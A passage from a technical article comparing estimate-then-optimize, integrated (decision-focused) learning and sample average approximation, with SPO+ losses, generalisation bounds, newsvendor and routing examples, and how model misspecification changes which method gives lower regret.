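| Predicted gap g (minutes) | Route taken | SPO loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | B | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | A | 0 | 0 |

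SPO+ has a slope wherever the predicted gap is below 10, half the true gap, so gradient descent keeps increasing the predicted gap up to that point, even after the forecast has the right ranking. In the classification case, SPO+ is the hinge loss used in support vector machines, a standard classification method that also requires a margin.

For larger problems, a usable gradient (strictly a subgradient, since the loss has kinks) is

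2[w(z) − w(2ẑ − z)].

Computing SPO+ requires solving the optimisation problem with costs of 2ẑ − z. If the resulting route differs from the one that was best in hindsight, the algorithm lowers the predicted costs of roads in the best route and raises those of roads in the other. In *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) compare SPO+ with a contrastive loss whose gradient becomes zero as soon as the forecast leads to the right decision. They prove that minimising SPO+ gives forecasts that are more robust to perturbation.

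A substitute is useful only if minimising it leads to good decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ is equivalent to minimising the SPO loss when the cost distribution is fully known, continuous and symmetric about its mean. The two-route case shows why symmetry matters. If the model can predict any gap, a positive prediction g minimises SPO+ when the true gap is as likely to exceed 2g as to be negative. For a symmetric distribution, that value of g is the mean gap.

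For a skewed distribution, the prediction that minimises SPO+ can differ from the mean. Suppose a side road saves 5 minutes on nine days out of ten but takes 95 minutes longer on the tenth, so that on average it is 5 minutes slower. Raising the predicted saving reduces SPO+ on each good day, until the prediction reaches 2.5 minutes, and increases it at the same rate on the bad day. The nine good days outweigh the bad one, however long its delay, so average SPO+ is lowest at a predicted saving of 2.5 minutes and the courier takes the side road. Minimising the SPO loss itself would put the courier on the main road. Delays are often skewed, so the symmetry condition matters in practice.

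### Smoothing the optimiser, or leaving it out

The other main approach keeps the decision cost but smooths the optimiser, so that its decision changes gradually with the forecast. For linear problems, a common method adds a penalty μ‖w‖² to the predicted cost, where w is the decision vector and ‖w‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The analyst can then differentiate the conditions that define the optimum to find how the decision responds to the forecast. After training, the analyst drops the penalty and solves the original problem to make real decisions.

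With two routes, the smoothed optimiser sends a share of the traffic along each. The share for A is

1/2 + g/(4μ),

cut off at 0 and 1. If μ is 1, the share changes only while the predicted times are within 2 minutes of each other. Outside that band it is exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient is zero again. Increasing μ to 50 widens the band to 100 minutes, but a predicted gap of 20 minutes then sends only 60 per cent of the traffic along the faster route. The smoothed problem no longer resembles the one the courier has to solve.

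Mandi and colleagues show that this difficulty is general, because smoothing makes the optimiser differentiable but leaves the decision cost constant over large regions. They recommend minimising a substitute such as SPO+ even when the optimiser is smooth, and in their experiments this gave lower regret on new cases than minimising regret directly. With a fast approximate solver, this approach matched the best existing methods and often cut training time to about a third. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) report that training on decision cost often converges unstably even when the gradients are exact or well approximated, because the loss is flat in some places and steep in others.

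Nonlinear costs raise a similar problem. Qi, Grigas and Shen (2021), in *Integrated Conditional Estimation-Optimization*, explain that constraints often make the optimal decision piecewise constant. Gradient methods then get stuck at parameters that are better than their neighbours but far from the best. To avoid this, they replace the optimiser during training with a smooth function that approximates it.

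All these methods can be slow, because training usually solves an optimisation problem for every record on every pass through the data. A thousand records and a hundred passes require 100,000 solutions, which would take 69 days at a minute each. Recent work tries to avoid this. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*, use a form of regression that takes costs into account. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, minimise

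‖z‖ × ‖ẑ − z/‖z‖‖²,

where ‖z‖ is the length of the cost vector. This is least squares with two changes: the model predicts only the direction of the costs, since their overall scale does not affect the decision, and records with larger costs count for more. The ideal forecast points in the same direction as the mean cost, so it leads to the right decision. Wan and Liu report decisions about as good as those of leading methods, with training times shorter by orders of magnitude. Their loss contains no information about which decisions are feasible, however, so it cannot concentrate accuracy on the particular options that compete.

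### What decision cost leaves out

The main statistical objection to IEO is that decision cost discards information. Two models that lead to the same choices on the past data score equally, even if one predicts accurately and the other does not. In the motorway example, every rising line that passes through 36 minutes at x = 6 has zero decision cost, including 6x, whose typical error is 26.3 minutes. Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with two roads and 20 observations, where any pair of lines that cross between 0.8 and 0.9 on the feature axis has zero SPO loss.

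These ties do little harm with so much data near the threshold, because the tied models make nearly the same decisions. When data are scarce, though, the models can make very different decisions on new cases. Loke, Tang and colleagues argue in *Decision-Driven Regularization* that integrated methods which do not control prediction accuracy can overfit and then perform worse than simple two-stage methods.

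They illustrate this with two routes, two features and four observations. The expected cost of route a is x₁ and that of route b is 1.5x₂, so b is better when x₂ is less than about 0.67x₁. The analyst does not know these expected costs but correctly assumes that each is a linear function of the features. The features in the table match the inequalities in their proof, and the observed costs are made up to satisfy the proof's conditions.

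| x₁ | x₂ | Expected cost of a | Expected cost of b | Observed cost of a | Observed cost of b | Cheaper route in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | b |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | b |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.3 | a |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | b |

Least squares recovers the true costs exactly from these four observations, because the errors happen to cancel. Its estimates therefore give the best possible rule, which is to take b when x₂ is at most 0.67x₁.

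The aim of IEO is to find a rule that would have picked the cheaper route every time. Each possible rule has the form "take b if x₂ ≤ r·x₁" for some ratio r, at least when the fitted coefficients have the usual signs. The first observation requires r to be at least 1, and the third requires it to be at most 2. The other two require only that r be at least 0.5 and 0.67, so they don't narrow the range. Every ratio from 1 to 2 therefore has zero decision cost, and the IEO criterion doesn't distinguish between them.

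The true ratio of 0.67 is not among them. In the first observation, b was cheaper only by chance, and the true rule would have chosen a and lost 0.3. IEO rejects the true rule because of this one accident, which is overspecialisation in a very small sample. Least squares is less sensitive to such accidents because it also uses the sizes of the costs. In the third observation, for example, it uses b's cost of 3.3, which is evidence about the coefficient of x₂, as well as the fact that a was cheaper.

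IEO cannot distinguish between the tied ratios using the data, but their expected costs can differ substantially. If both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best rule has an expected cost of 0.389. A ratio of 1 adds 0.028 to this, or 7 per cent, while a ratio of 2 adds 0.153, or 39 per cent.

The example shows how fitting to decision cost can discard evidence that would have led to a better rule. It favours least squares, since the linear model is correct and the noise does not change the least-squares estimates, so it does not show that IEO usually does worse with four observations.

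Defenders of integrated methods can reply that hardly anyone trains on the raw decision cost. Substitutes such as SPO+ depend on the size of the predicted differences, so they recover some of the lost information. In the motorway example, SPO+ is zero only for lines through the right point with a slope of at least 9, which 12x − 36 satisfies and 6x does not.

On the four observations, though, SPO+ does not help much. For any ratio strictly between 1 and 2, multiplying all the coefficients by a large enough number makes the predicted gaps exceed half the observed ones, which brings SPO+ to zero. SPO+ can be brought to zero in the same way whenever some model gets every past decision strictly right, which is more likely when observations are few and the model has many parameters. A slight penalty on large coefficients would select a ratio of about 1.12, which is better than most of the others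 but still on the wrong side of 1. SPO+ uses more of the information in the costs when noise makes it impossible to get every past decision right, because minimising it then requires a trade-off between errors of different sizes.

Wan and Liu's loss restores more because it is a weighted form of least squares. On the four observations it has a single solution, with a ratio of 0.66, which is nearly the true value. However, least squares itself is exactly right here, so a weighted form of it could be expected to do well.

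### What generalisation bounds guarantee

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's expected loss can exceed its average loss on the sample. The simplest version applies to M candidate models, fixed in advance, whose losses are always between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples that might have been drawn, every one of the M models satisfies

expected loss ≤ average loss on the sample + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

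With 1,000 candidates and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is 0.22 for 100 observations. For four observations it is 1.11, which is no use because the loss cannot exceed 1.

A linear model has infinitely many possible coefficients, so counting candidate models does not work. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti et al., 2019) instead uses the Natarajan dimension, which measures how freely a family of models can assign different decisions to different observations. It is the size of the largest set of observations for which we can choose two different decisions per observation and the family can produce every combination of those choices. A family that can produce more combinations can more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

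If the feasible region has flat faces and a finite number of corners, the bound of El Balghiti and colleagues grows at most with the logarithm of the number of corners. This helps with routing problems, where that number can be huge. A grid of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite ends of its diagonal, but the logarithm of that number is only about 26. For feasible regions in general, the bounds scale poorly with the number of unknown costs. El Balghiti and colleagues obtain much better ones for strongly convex regions, whose boundaries curve everywhere. Their analysis resembles the theory of classification margins, in which a prediction far from the boundary between two decisions is safer than one close to it. Qi and colleagues prove bounds for nonlinear costs, after adding a term to the optimisation problem that prevents abrupt changes in its decision.

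IEO selects the model with the lowest cost on the sample. Because bounds of this kind hold for every model in the family at once, the expected cost of the selected model approaches the lowest achievable within the family as data accumulate. Least squares has no such guarantee when the model is misspecified. In the motorway example, it still gives a threshold of 5 however many trips the analyst records, although other straight lines give the correct threshold of 6.

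The bounds do not show which method is better on a sample of a given size. The least-squares model belongs to the same family, so the same inequality applies to it. An upper bound can also be far above the true value, because it must hold for the least favourable distribution and the proof may be loose. If theorems guarantee that one method's regret is at most 10 and another's is at most 6, their actual regrets could still be 2 and 5. Ranking two methods requires knowing how fast each one's regret actually falls as the sample grows, or showing that a lower bound on one's regret exceeds an upper bound on the other's.

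## When the model is correct: why the two-stage method has the smaller error

Generalisation bounds give only an upper limit on IEO's regret, so they cannot show whether ETO does better. To compare the methods, Elmachtoub and colleagues derive the distribution of each method's regret for large samples. They find that if the costs are smooth and the model is well-specified, ETO has the smallest regret, followed by IEO and then SAA. They find the reverse order when the model is wrong.

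### The theorem

In a smooth, well-specified problem, the regret of all three methods shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The theorem therefore concerns n times the regret, which does not vanish. As n grows, its distribution approaches a limit G that depends on the method, and

G(ETO) ⪯ G(IEO) ⪯ G(SAA).

The symbol ⪯ stands for first-order stochastic dominance. For two random quantities X and Y, X ⪯ Y means that

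P(X > t) ≤ P(Y > t) for every t.

Elmachtoub and colleagues show by example that this ordering is stricter than a ranking of averages. In their example, X always equals 1, and Y is equally likely to be ½ or 2. X has a lower average than Y, as well as a lower average square and lower higher moments. But X ⪯ Y is false, because X always exceeds ½ and Y exceeds it only half the time.

The theorem allows ties. If the cost is the squared error (w − z)² and demand is normal with an unknown mean, all three methods choose the sample mean and have the same regret. The size of ETO's advantage therefore depends on how much the decision changes when the same data are used to minimise the cost rather than to maximise the likelihood.

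### Why the ranking holds

At the best decision w*, the slope of the expected cost is zero, so the loss from a small error depends on the square of the error:

regret ≈ ½ H (w − w*)²,

where H is the curvature of the expected cost at w*. In a large sample, each method's decision is approximately normal around w* with variance V/n, where V depends on the method. Substituting this gives

n × regret ≈ ½ H V Z²,

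where Z is a standard normal variable. The curvature H belongs to the problem and Z has the same distribution for every method, so only V can separate them. A method with a smaller V has a smaller regret for every value of Z, which is why the ranking covers the whole distribution. With several decisions or parameters, H and V become matrices, and Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that a smaller covariance matrix has the same effect.

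ETO has a smaller error than IEO because of the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for unbiased estimates of a parameter. The minimum is low when small changes in the parameter would make the observed data much less probable. ETO's maximum likelihood estimate reaches this minimum in large samples. IEO estimates θ from the same data by a different criterion, so under the theorem's conditions its large-sample variance can equal the minimum but not fall below it.

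IEO beats SAA for another reason, which is that it searches only the decisions that are optimal for some θ, while SAA searches every possible decision. If the model is well-specified, the best decision is among those IEO searches, so the restriction does no harm. It also removes some of the directions in which sampling error could move the decision. If parameters and decisions correspond one to one near the optimum, the restriction removes no directions, and IEO and SAA have the same limit.

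### The newsvendor's mean and median

The exponential newsvendor has one decision and one parameter, so IEO and SAA both order the sample median. ETO orders ln 2 times the sample mean. If mean demand is 1, the curvature H is also 1. In large samples, the variance of a sample median is 1/(4nf²), where f is the probability density at the true median. For exponential demand f is ½, so the variance is 1/n and the regret of IEO is about 0.5/n, compared with the 0.24/n found earlier for ETO.

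The exact regret of IEO is also easy to calculate when n is odd. Ordering w instead of ln 2 costs the newsvendor

2e^(−w) + w − 1 − ln 2.

If demand z is exponential, e^(−z) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The middle one of an odd number of such values averages ½, so the first term averages 1 and cancels the −1. That leaves the average of the sample median minus ln 2. The smallest of n exponential demands averages 1/n, the gap to the next averages 1/(n − 1), and so on up to the median. Adding these gives

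expected regret = 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n − ln 2, where k = (n + 1)/2.

For five observations this is 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 − 0.693 = 0.090.

| Observations | Regret of ETO | Regret of IEO and SAA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.307 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.140 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 2.1 |
| 51 | 0.0047 | 0.0097 | 2.1 |

The best possible profit is 0.307, so a newsvendor who uses IEO with one observation makes nothing on average. Large losses are also more common under IEO. With five observations, the chance of losing more than 0.1, about a third of the best profit, is 27 per cent for IEO and 13 per cent for ETO.

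The median does worse because it doesn't depend on much of the information in the data. If the highest of five demands had been 6 instead of 3, the median would be the same. Under an exponential model, the size of that observation is informative about mean demand, and the sample mean reflects it. This is an advantage only if demand is exponential.

The three methods have different regrets in the earlier example of ten papers, if the papers' demands are independent and share one mean. SAA orders the median of each paper's own n demands, so its total regret is about 10 × 0.5/n = 5/n. IEO orders the median of all 10n demands for every paper, so its regret is 0.5/(10n) per paper and 0.5/n in total. ETO uses the mean of the same 10n demands and has a total regret of 0.24/n. Here, knowing that the papers share a mean reduces regret by a factor of ten, and using maximum likelihood reduces it by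 a further factor of about two.

### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem requires the expected cost to be smooth and curved at the optimum. Averaging over a continuous distribution smooths out kinks in the cost of a single outcome, such as those in the newsvendor's cost, so these are allowed. But if the newsvendor must order in bundles of fifty, a small change in the estimate usually has no effect on her order and occasionally changes it by fifty. Regret is then no longer a quadratic function of the error, and the same is true when the decision is a choice of route.

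The family of distributions must also be smooth. Demand that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to θ breaks this condition, because θ determines which demands are possible, but ETO benefits in this case. It estimates θ as the largest demand observed, and with θ = 1 and the usual prices its expected regret is 1/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)), which shrinks much faster than 1/n. With five observations, the expected regret is 0.012 for ETO and 0.036 for IEO, which again orders the median.

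A third condition is that the data can identify the parameters, both through the likelihood and through the decisions. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that their assumptions imply that there are no more parameters than decision variables. With more parameters, many values of θ could lead to the same best decision and therefore the same decision cost. The condition excludes ordinary cases, such as a newsvendor with one product and normal demand whose mean and standard deviation are both unknown. ETO still does better than IEO in this example. At her prices ETO orders the sample mean and IEO the sample median, and for normal demand the median's large-sample variance is 1.57 times that of the mean. The restriction seems to be needed only for this method of proof, since one can compare the decisions directly.

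The number of parameters also stays fixed as n grows. Elmachtoub and colleagues warn that when data are limited, a correct model may need so many parameters that a smaller, wrong model gives better decisions.

### What remains unproved for a handful of observations

The theorem does not give a sample size at which the ranking begins to hold, and it can fail in very small samples even when the model is correct. Suppose the newsvendor's selling price is 4 instead of 2, demand is exponential with mean 1, and she has a single observation. The best order is now ln 4 ≈ 1.39. ETO orders 1.39 times the observed demand, and IEO orders the observed demand itself. If she orders a multiple a of one observation, her expected profit is

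4a/(1 + a) − a.

This equals 1.00 for IEO and 0.94 for ETO. The best multiple happens to be 1, so IEO gets it right by luck, while ETO adjusts too much to a noisy estimate. With two observations ETO is ahead again, at 1.22 to IEO's 1.17.

These reversals can happen because both steps of the argument are approximations. With few observations, the decisions are not normally distributed around the optimum, and their errors can be too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate. The Cramér–Rao argument also doesn't guarantee that maximum likelihood leads to the best decision at any particular sample size. At the original prices, for example, a different multiple of the sample mean earns more than ETO.

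*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error in the large-sample approximation to the distribution of regret. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is of order n^(−1/4) for a model with one parameter and n^(−1/2) for a model with more. The constants depend on the problem and are unspecified. If the constant were 1, the leading term for one parameter and 50 observations would be about 1.2, including the logarithmic factor. The bound would then be uninformative, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

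The approximation can be accurate even when the bound is weak. For the exponential newsvendor with five observations, the large-sample formulas give regrets of 0.048 and 0.100, close to the exact 0.045 and 0.090. But the theorems do not guarantee this accuracy, so someone with five observations of an unfamiliar quantity would have to check it by simulation.

### Constraints, features and simulations

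Elmachtoub and colleagues extend the ranking to problems with known constraints, such as a limit on total stock. A proof that ignores constraints does not carry over, because constraints help SAA by making its decisions vary less. For example, if the newsvendor always uses all her storage space, an unlucky sample can change how she divides the space between products but not the total. Under additional conditions on how the constraints behave near the optimum, the order is still ETO, IEO, SAA.

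They also extend the comparison of ETO and IEO, but not SAA, to decisions that depend on features, with regret averaged over the features. The proof applies the Cramér–Rao bound at each value of the features and then combines the results.

Their main simulation is a newsvendor problem with five products. Demand for product j is normal with mean 3j and standard deviation 1. The model correctly assumes a mean of jθ and a standard deviation of 1, so θ is the only unknown. Each unit of unmet demand costs 5 and each unsold unit costs 1. They plot regret, but the theorem's limits can be calculated for this set-up. The lowest possible expected cost is 7.50.

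| Method | Large-sample regret | Predicted regret at n = 10 | Share of lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 0.75/n | 0.075 | 1% |
| IEO | 1.67/n | 0.167 | 2% |
| SAA | 8.34/n | 0.834 | 11% |

In the simulations, which used 10 to 50 observations and 50 random data sets, ETO did best and SAA worst at every sample size. The ranking was the same when total stock was limited to 40, which is less than the total of about 50 that would be best without the limit. It was also the same in a one-product problem with two features and larger samples.

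A two-product version tested stochastic dominance more directly, using 500 simulated data sets to estimate how often n times the regret exceeded 0.5, 1 and 1.5. For a threshold of 1, the theoretical limits are 25 per cent for ETO, 44 per cent for IEO and 74 per cent for SAA. The simulated frequencies followed this order, and so did the first three moments of the regret, even in small samples.

The maximum-likelihood formula in the paper's appendix divides total demand by n(1 + 2 + … + 5), but this does not maximise the likelihood stated beside it. The correct estimate gives more weight to products with larger means. If the simulations used the printed formula, the regret of ETO with five products was about 22 per cent higher than it should have been. ETO still came first, so correcting the formula would widen its lead.

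Their portfolio problem had two assets whose returns were normal with known spreads and unknown means. The cost combined the portfolio's variance and expected return. With 10 to 50 observations and 100 random data sets, ETO again did best and SAA worst.

These experiments suggest that the ranking often holds long before the sample is large, but their conditions favour ETO more than the sample sizes imply. In the five-product problem, ten days of records provide fifty demands from which to estimate a single number, and the analyst already knows the standard deviation. An analyst with ten observations who also had to learn the shape of the distribution would be in a much weaker position.

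Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from dependent data. They simulated portfolios of 2, 5 and 10 assets whose returns depended on earlier returns. When the model was well-specified, ETO's regret was of the same order of magnitude as that of a rule designed for the sample size, and substantially lower than that of the machine-learning methods they tried.

### Linear costs and near-ties

Linear problems such as route choice need a separate theory because their optimal decisions can jump as costs change. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares ETO and IEO for linear costs that depend on features. ETO fits the expected costs by least squares. Both methods use the same family of models, which contains the true relationship between features and expected costs.

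Without further assumptions, the upper bounds on regret fall at about the same rate for both methods, n^(−1/2). These bounds have to cover problems in which the two best options are nearly equal for almost every value of the features, so that even a tiny error can change the decision. Close choices are less common in most real problems. A courier, for example, may face one on some days but not every day.

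Hu and colleagues express this as a margin condition. Let Δ(x) be the difference in expected cost between the best option and the next best when the features are x. The condition is that, for some constants C and α,

P(0 < Δ(x) ≤ δ) ≤ (Cδ)^α for every δ > 0.

A larger α means near-ties are rarer. When α is 0, the condition imposes no restriction. A value of 1 is typical when the features vary continuously and the expected costs are linear in them, since halving δ then roughly halves the chance of a gap that small. Under this condition and some technical ones, the upper bounds for the two methods fall at different rates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

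| α | Regret bound for ETO | Regret bound for IEO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) |
| 2 | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) |
| General | n^(−(1+α)/2) | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) |

ETO's predictions have errors of about n^(−1/2). An error of that size changes the decision only if the gap between the options is no larger, which happens with probability of order n^(−α/2). When the decision does change, the loss is at most about n^(−1/2). Multiplying the probability by the loss gives ETO's rate of n^(−(1+α)/2).

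An example from the paper illustrates IEO. The decision is either +1 or −1, and its cost is that number times Y. Y is a feature x, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The right decision is therefore +1 when x is negative and −1 when it is positive. The analyst knows that the expected value of Y given x is x − θ but does not know that θ is 0, and so must find the value of x at which to switch decisions. Switching at θ instead of 0 produces a regret of θ²/2.

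ETO estimates θ as the average of x minus the average of Y. This estimate uses every observation and has variance 1/n, and the expected regret is 1/(2n).

Suppose IEO compares a switching point of 0 with a small positive θ. The two rules make different decisions only when x lies between 0 and θ, so only about nθ/2 of the observations affect the comparison. Their noise changes the difference in average cost by about √(2θ/n), while the true difference is θ²/2. The noise can hide the true difference until θ is of order n^(−1/3), so IEO's regret is of order n^(−2/3). With eight times as much data, ETO's regret falls to an eighth, but IEO's falls only to about a quarter.

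Hu and colleagues simulated this example 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of regret against sample size was −1.02 for ETO and −0.669 for IEO, almost exactly as the theory predicts.

That agreement matters because the rates in the table are only upper bounds. There is also a lower bound, which shows that no method can improve on IEO's rate in general if it assumes only that the right policy belongs to a given class. But ETO also assumes a correct model of the costs, and the hardest cases for the lower bound need not satisfy that model. So the lower bound does not prove that IEO is slower in every well-specified problem. The example shows that it can be slower because it learns only from observations near a switching point, and this reason applies much more widely.

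The ratio of IEO's loss to ETO's also keeps growing in the linear example as data accumulate, whereas in the exponential newsvendor problem, which is smooth, it stays at about two. This is mildly reassuring when data are scarce, because the difference in rates has had less effect by then, though the rates alone do not determine which method has the smaller loss at n = 10.

Hu and colleagues also tested a shortest-path problem on a grid of 5 by 5 nodes, with 40 roads and five features, using 50 to 1,000 observations. Exact IEO was too hard to compute, so they trained on SPO+ instead. With a correct model, which had 31 terms for each road, ETO could achieve lower regret than SPO+. They also tried a flexible kernel model, which could approximate the true costs but not match them exactly. ETO did only slightly worse with this model than with the correct one, and better than SPO+ with the same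 kernel model, a more useful result for practice. With a simple linear model that was clearly wrong, SPO+ did better than ETO.

A flexible model therefore gives ETO some protection against choosing the wrong family, but its regret bound falls more slowly as the sample size n grows. For a version of ETO that assumes only that the expected costs are smooth, Hu and colleagues derive a regret bound of order n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+p)), where β is roughly the number of derivatives and p the number of features. With two derivatives, five features and α = 1, this is n^(−0.44), much slower than the n^(−1) for a correct model with a fixed number of parameters. Much of ETO's advantage in rate thus comes from knowing the form of the relationship in advance.

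## When the model is wrong: bias, variance and the sample size at which the ranking changes

If the family of distributions contains the true one, ETO performs best in large samples and SAA performs worst. If it does not, ETO and IEO can converge to a suboptimal decision, and the large-sample ranking reverses. The ranking may not reverse in small samples, because a method that converges to a slightly suboptimal decision can still beat one whose decisions vary widely around the best one.

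### Where each method settles

With unlimited data, SAA minimises the true expected cost and so finds the best decision, w*. IEO finds the best of the decisions w(θ) that are optimal for some distribution in the family. ETO selects the distribution in the family with the highest expected log-likelihood, or equivalently the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, and takes the decision that is optimal for that distribution.

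Let κ be the regret that remains with unlimited data. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that

κ(ETO) ≥ κ(IEO) ≥ κ(SAA) = 0.

The result holds because ETO's final decision is one of the w(θ), so it cannot be better than the best of them, which cannot be better than w*. It also holds when there are known constraints and, for ETO and IEO, when decisions depend on features.

Suppose the newsvendor sells two papers at the usual prices. Demand for the first is uniform between 0 and 2, and demand for the second is independent and uniform between 0 and 3. The best orders are the medians, 1 and 1.5, which earn 1.25 in total. She wrongly assumes that both demands are exponential with the same mean. ETO then estimates a common mean of 1.25 and orders 1.25 ln 2 ≈ 0.87 of each paper, for a regret of 0.143. IEO must also order the same quantity of each, but it finds the best common quantity, 1.2, for a regret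 of 0.05. SAA orders each paper's own median and has no regret.

IEO removes the part of the loss caused by fitting the wrong feature of the data, but not the part caused by treating the two papers as identical, because every model in the family treats them that way.

### A crossover in the newsvendor problem

Now suppose she sells only the first paper, with demand uniform on 0 to 2, and still assumes that it is exponential. An order of w earns w − w²/2 on average. The best order is 1, which earns 0.5, and the regret of any other order up to 2 is

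½(w − 1)².

Average regret is therefore half the sum of the squared decision bias and the decision variance. ETO orders ln 2 times the sample mean. This averages 0.693, which is 0.307 too low, and its variance is (ln 2)²/(3n), so

expected regret of ETO = ½(0.307² + 0.160/n) = 0.0471 + 0.0801/n.

With one product, IEO again orders the sample median, as SAA does. For odd n the median averages exactly 1 and has variance 1/(n + 2), so

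expected regret of IEO = 0.5/(n + 2).

| Observations | Regret of ETO | Regret of IEO and SAA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| 7 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| 21 | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| 101 | 0.048 | 0.005 |

ETO does better than IEO with five observations but worse with seven. The exponential model is badly wrong here, since it makes small demands the most common and allows demands of any size. It still helps the newsvendor when she has five days of records or fewer. With more records, ETO hardly improves, and its profit is always at least 9 per cent below the best possible.

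The crossover comes later when the bias is smaller. If IEO has no bias and both methods face the same curvature, their regrets are roughly equal when

n = (variance constant of IEO − variance constant of ETO) / (bias of ETO)²,

where a variance constant is n times the variance of the decision in large samples. For uniform demand this gives (1 − 0.16)/0.307² ≈ 9, slightly too high because the median's variance is 1/(n + 2) and not 1/n. The bias enters as a square, so halving it makes the crossover come at about four times as many observations.

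With two papers, each of the three methods performs best in turn. The next table gives exact figures for ETO and SAA. The figures for IEO are approximate and assume an order quantity halfway between the two middle demands when they differ.

| Observations of each paper | ETO | IEO | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |

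IEO does best at intermediate sample sizes because it has less bias than ETO and less variance than SAA. Pooling the demands of both papers reduces the variance of its order quantities, and it avoids some of ETO's bias by not relying on the exponential shape.

A wrong model does not always lead to a crossover. If the newsvendor assumes that the uniform demand for her one paper is normal, she orders the sample mean under ETO. The mean and median of a uniform distribution are equal, so ETO has no bias, and its expected regret is 0.167/n. This equals IEO's regret at n = 1 and is lower at every larger odd n, approaching a third of IEO's regret as n grows. The choice of method therefore depends less on whether the model is formally misspecified than on how far its error moves the decision.

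### Experiments with a wrong model

Elmachtoub and colleagues repeated their simulations with models that were deliberately wrong. In the five-product newsvendor problem, they modelled demands as normal with standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, when the true value was 1 for every product. SAA did best and ETO worst at every sample size from 10 to 50. They found the same reversal when they limited total stock, in a problem with features (for ETO and IEO), and in a portfolio problem.

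These models were far from the truth. For the first product, the wrong standard deviation makes ETO order nearly four units too many. As the sample grows, ETO's regret over the five products approaches about 7.6, which doubles the lowest possible cost of 7.5. IEO can compensate only by lowering its estimate of θ, which affects all five products at once, and its regret still approaches about 6.8. SAA's regret is only about 0.8 with ten observations, so one would expect it to do much better. The experiments confirm the direction of the theorem, but they do not show what happens when a model is slightly wrong.

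Another experiment in the same paper addresses this by gradually correcting the model. The assumed standard deviation for product j is γ + (1 − γ)(6 − j), which is correct for every product when γ = 1. ETO did best when γ was close to 1, and the ranking gradually reversed as γ moved away from 1.

With γ = 0.9, the assumed standard deviations run from 1.4 down to 1, and the limiting regrets are about 0.19 for ETO and 0.15 for IEO. By the large-sample formulas, ETO should rank first up to about 24 observations, IEO from there to about 45, and SAA after that. A model that overstates one product's standard deviation by 40 per cent can therefore still be the best choice with three weeks of daily records.

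### Comparing the chances of a large regret

Taken together, the theorems for correct and wrong models suggest that the ranking flips as soon as the model is wrong by any amount at all. That is true only in the limit. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub and colleagues study how the comparison between ETO and IEO changes with the size of the error. Their main measure of misspecification is

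δ = κ(ETO) − κ(IEO),

the difference in true expected cost between the decisions on which the two methods settle. It is 0.047 for the single paper with an exponential model, 0.093 for the two papers, and 0 for the normal model. So δ measures the harm that a wrong model does to ETO in particular. It can be zero when the model is wrong, and even when both methods settle on the same poor decision.

Each method's regret has three parts: a constant κ, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n. Whatever the model, IEO is at least as good as ETO on the first two, which is called a "universal double benefit". The first benefit is that κ(IEO) is never above κ(ETO).

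The second benefit of IEO is that small errors in θ have only a squared effect on regret, because IEO settles at the lowest expected cost within its family, where the slope is zero. ETO usually settles where the slope is not zero, so an error in the order changes its regret in direct proportion. With uniform demand and the exponential model, ETO's order settles at 0.693, where each additional unit would still add 0.307 to expected profit, and its regret varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.12/√n.

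These proportional errors are as likely to reduce regret as to increase it, so they cancel on average and the formula for ETO's expected regret has no 1/√n term. The second benefit is therefore a smaller spread of regret, not a lower average, and it too needs a reasonably large sample. With 101 observations, the standard deviation of regret is 0.012 for ETO and 0.007 for IEO, but with seven observations it is 0.049 for ETO and 0.067 for IEO.

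Neither method is always better on the part of the regret that shrinks like 1/n. ETO does better on it when the model is correct, and Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that ETO still does better, in the sense of stochastic dominance, when the model is slightly wrong. Their condition is that the variances and curvatures under the true distribution are close enough to those under the best-fitting member of the family. ETO may still have the larger total regret, because the constant part may outweigh the 1/n part.

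To combine the parts, they compare the probabilities that each method's regret reaches a threshold t:

D = P(regret of ETO ≥ t) − P(regret of IEO ≥ t).

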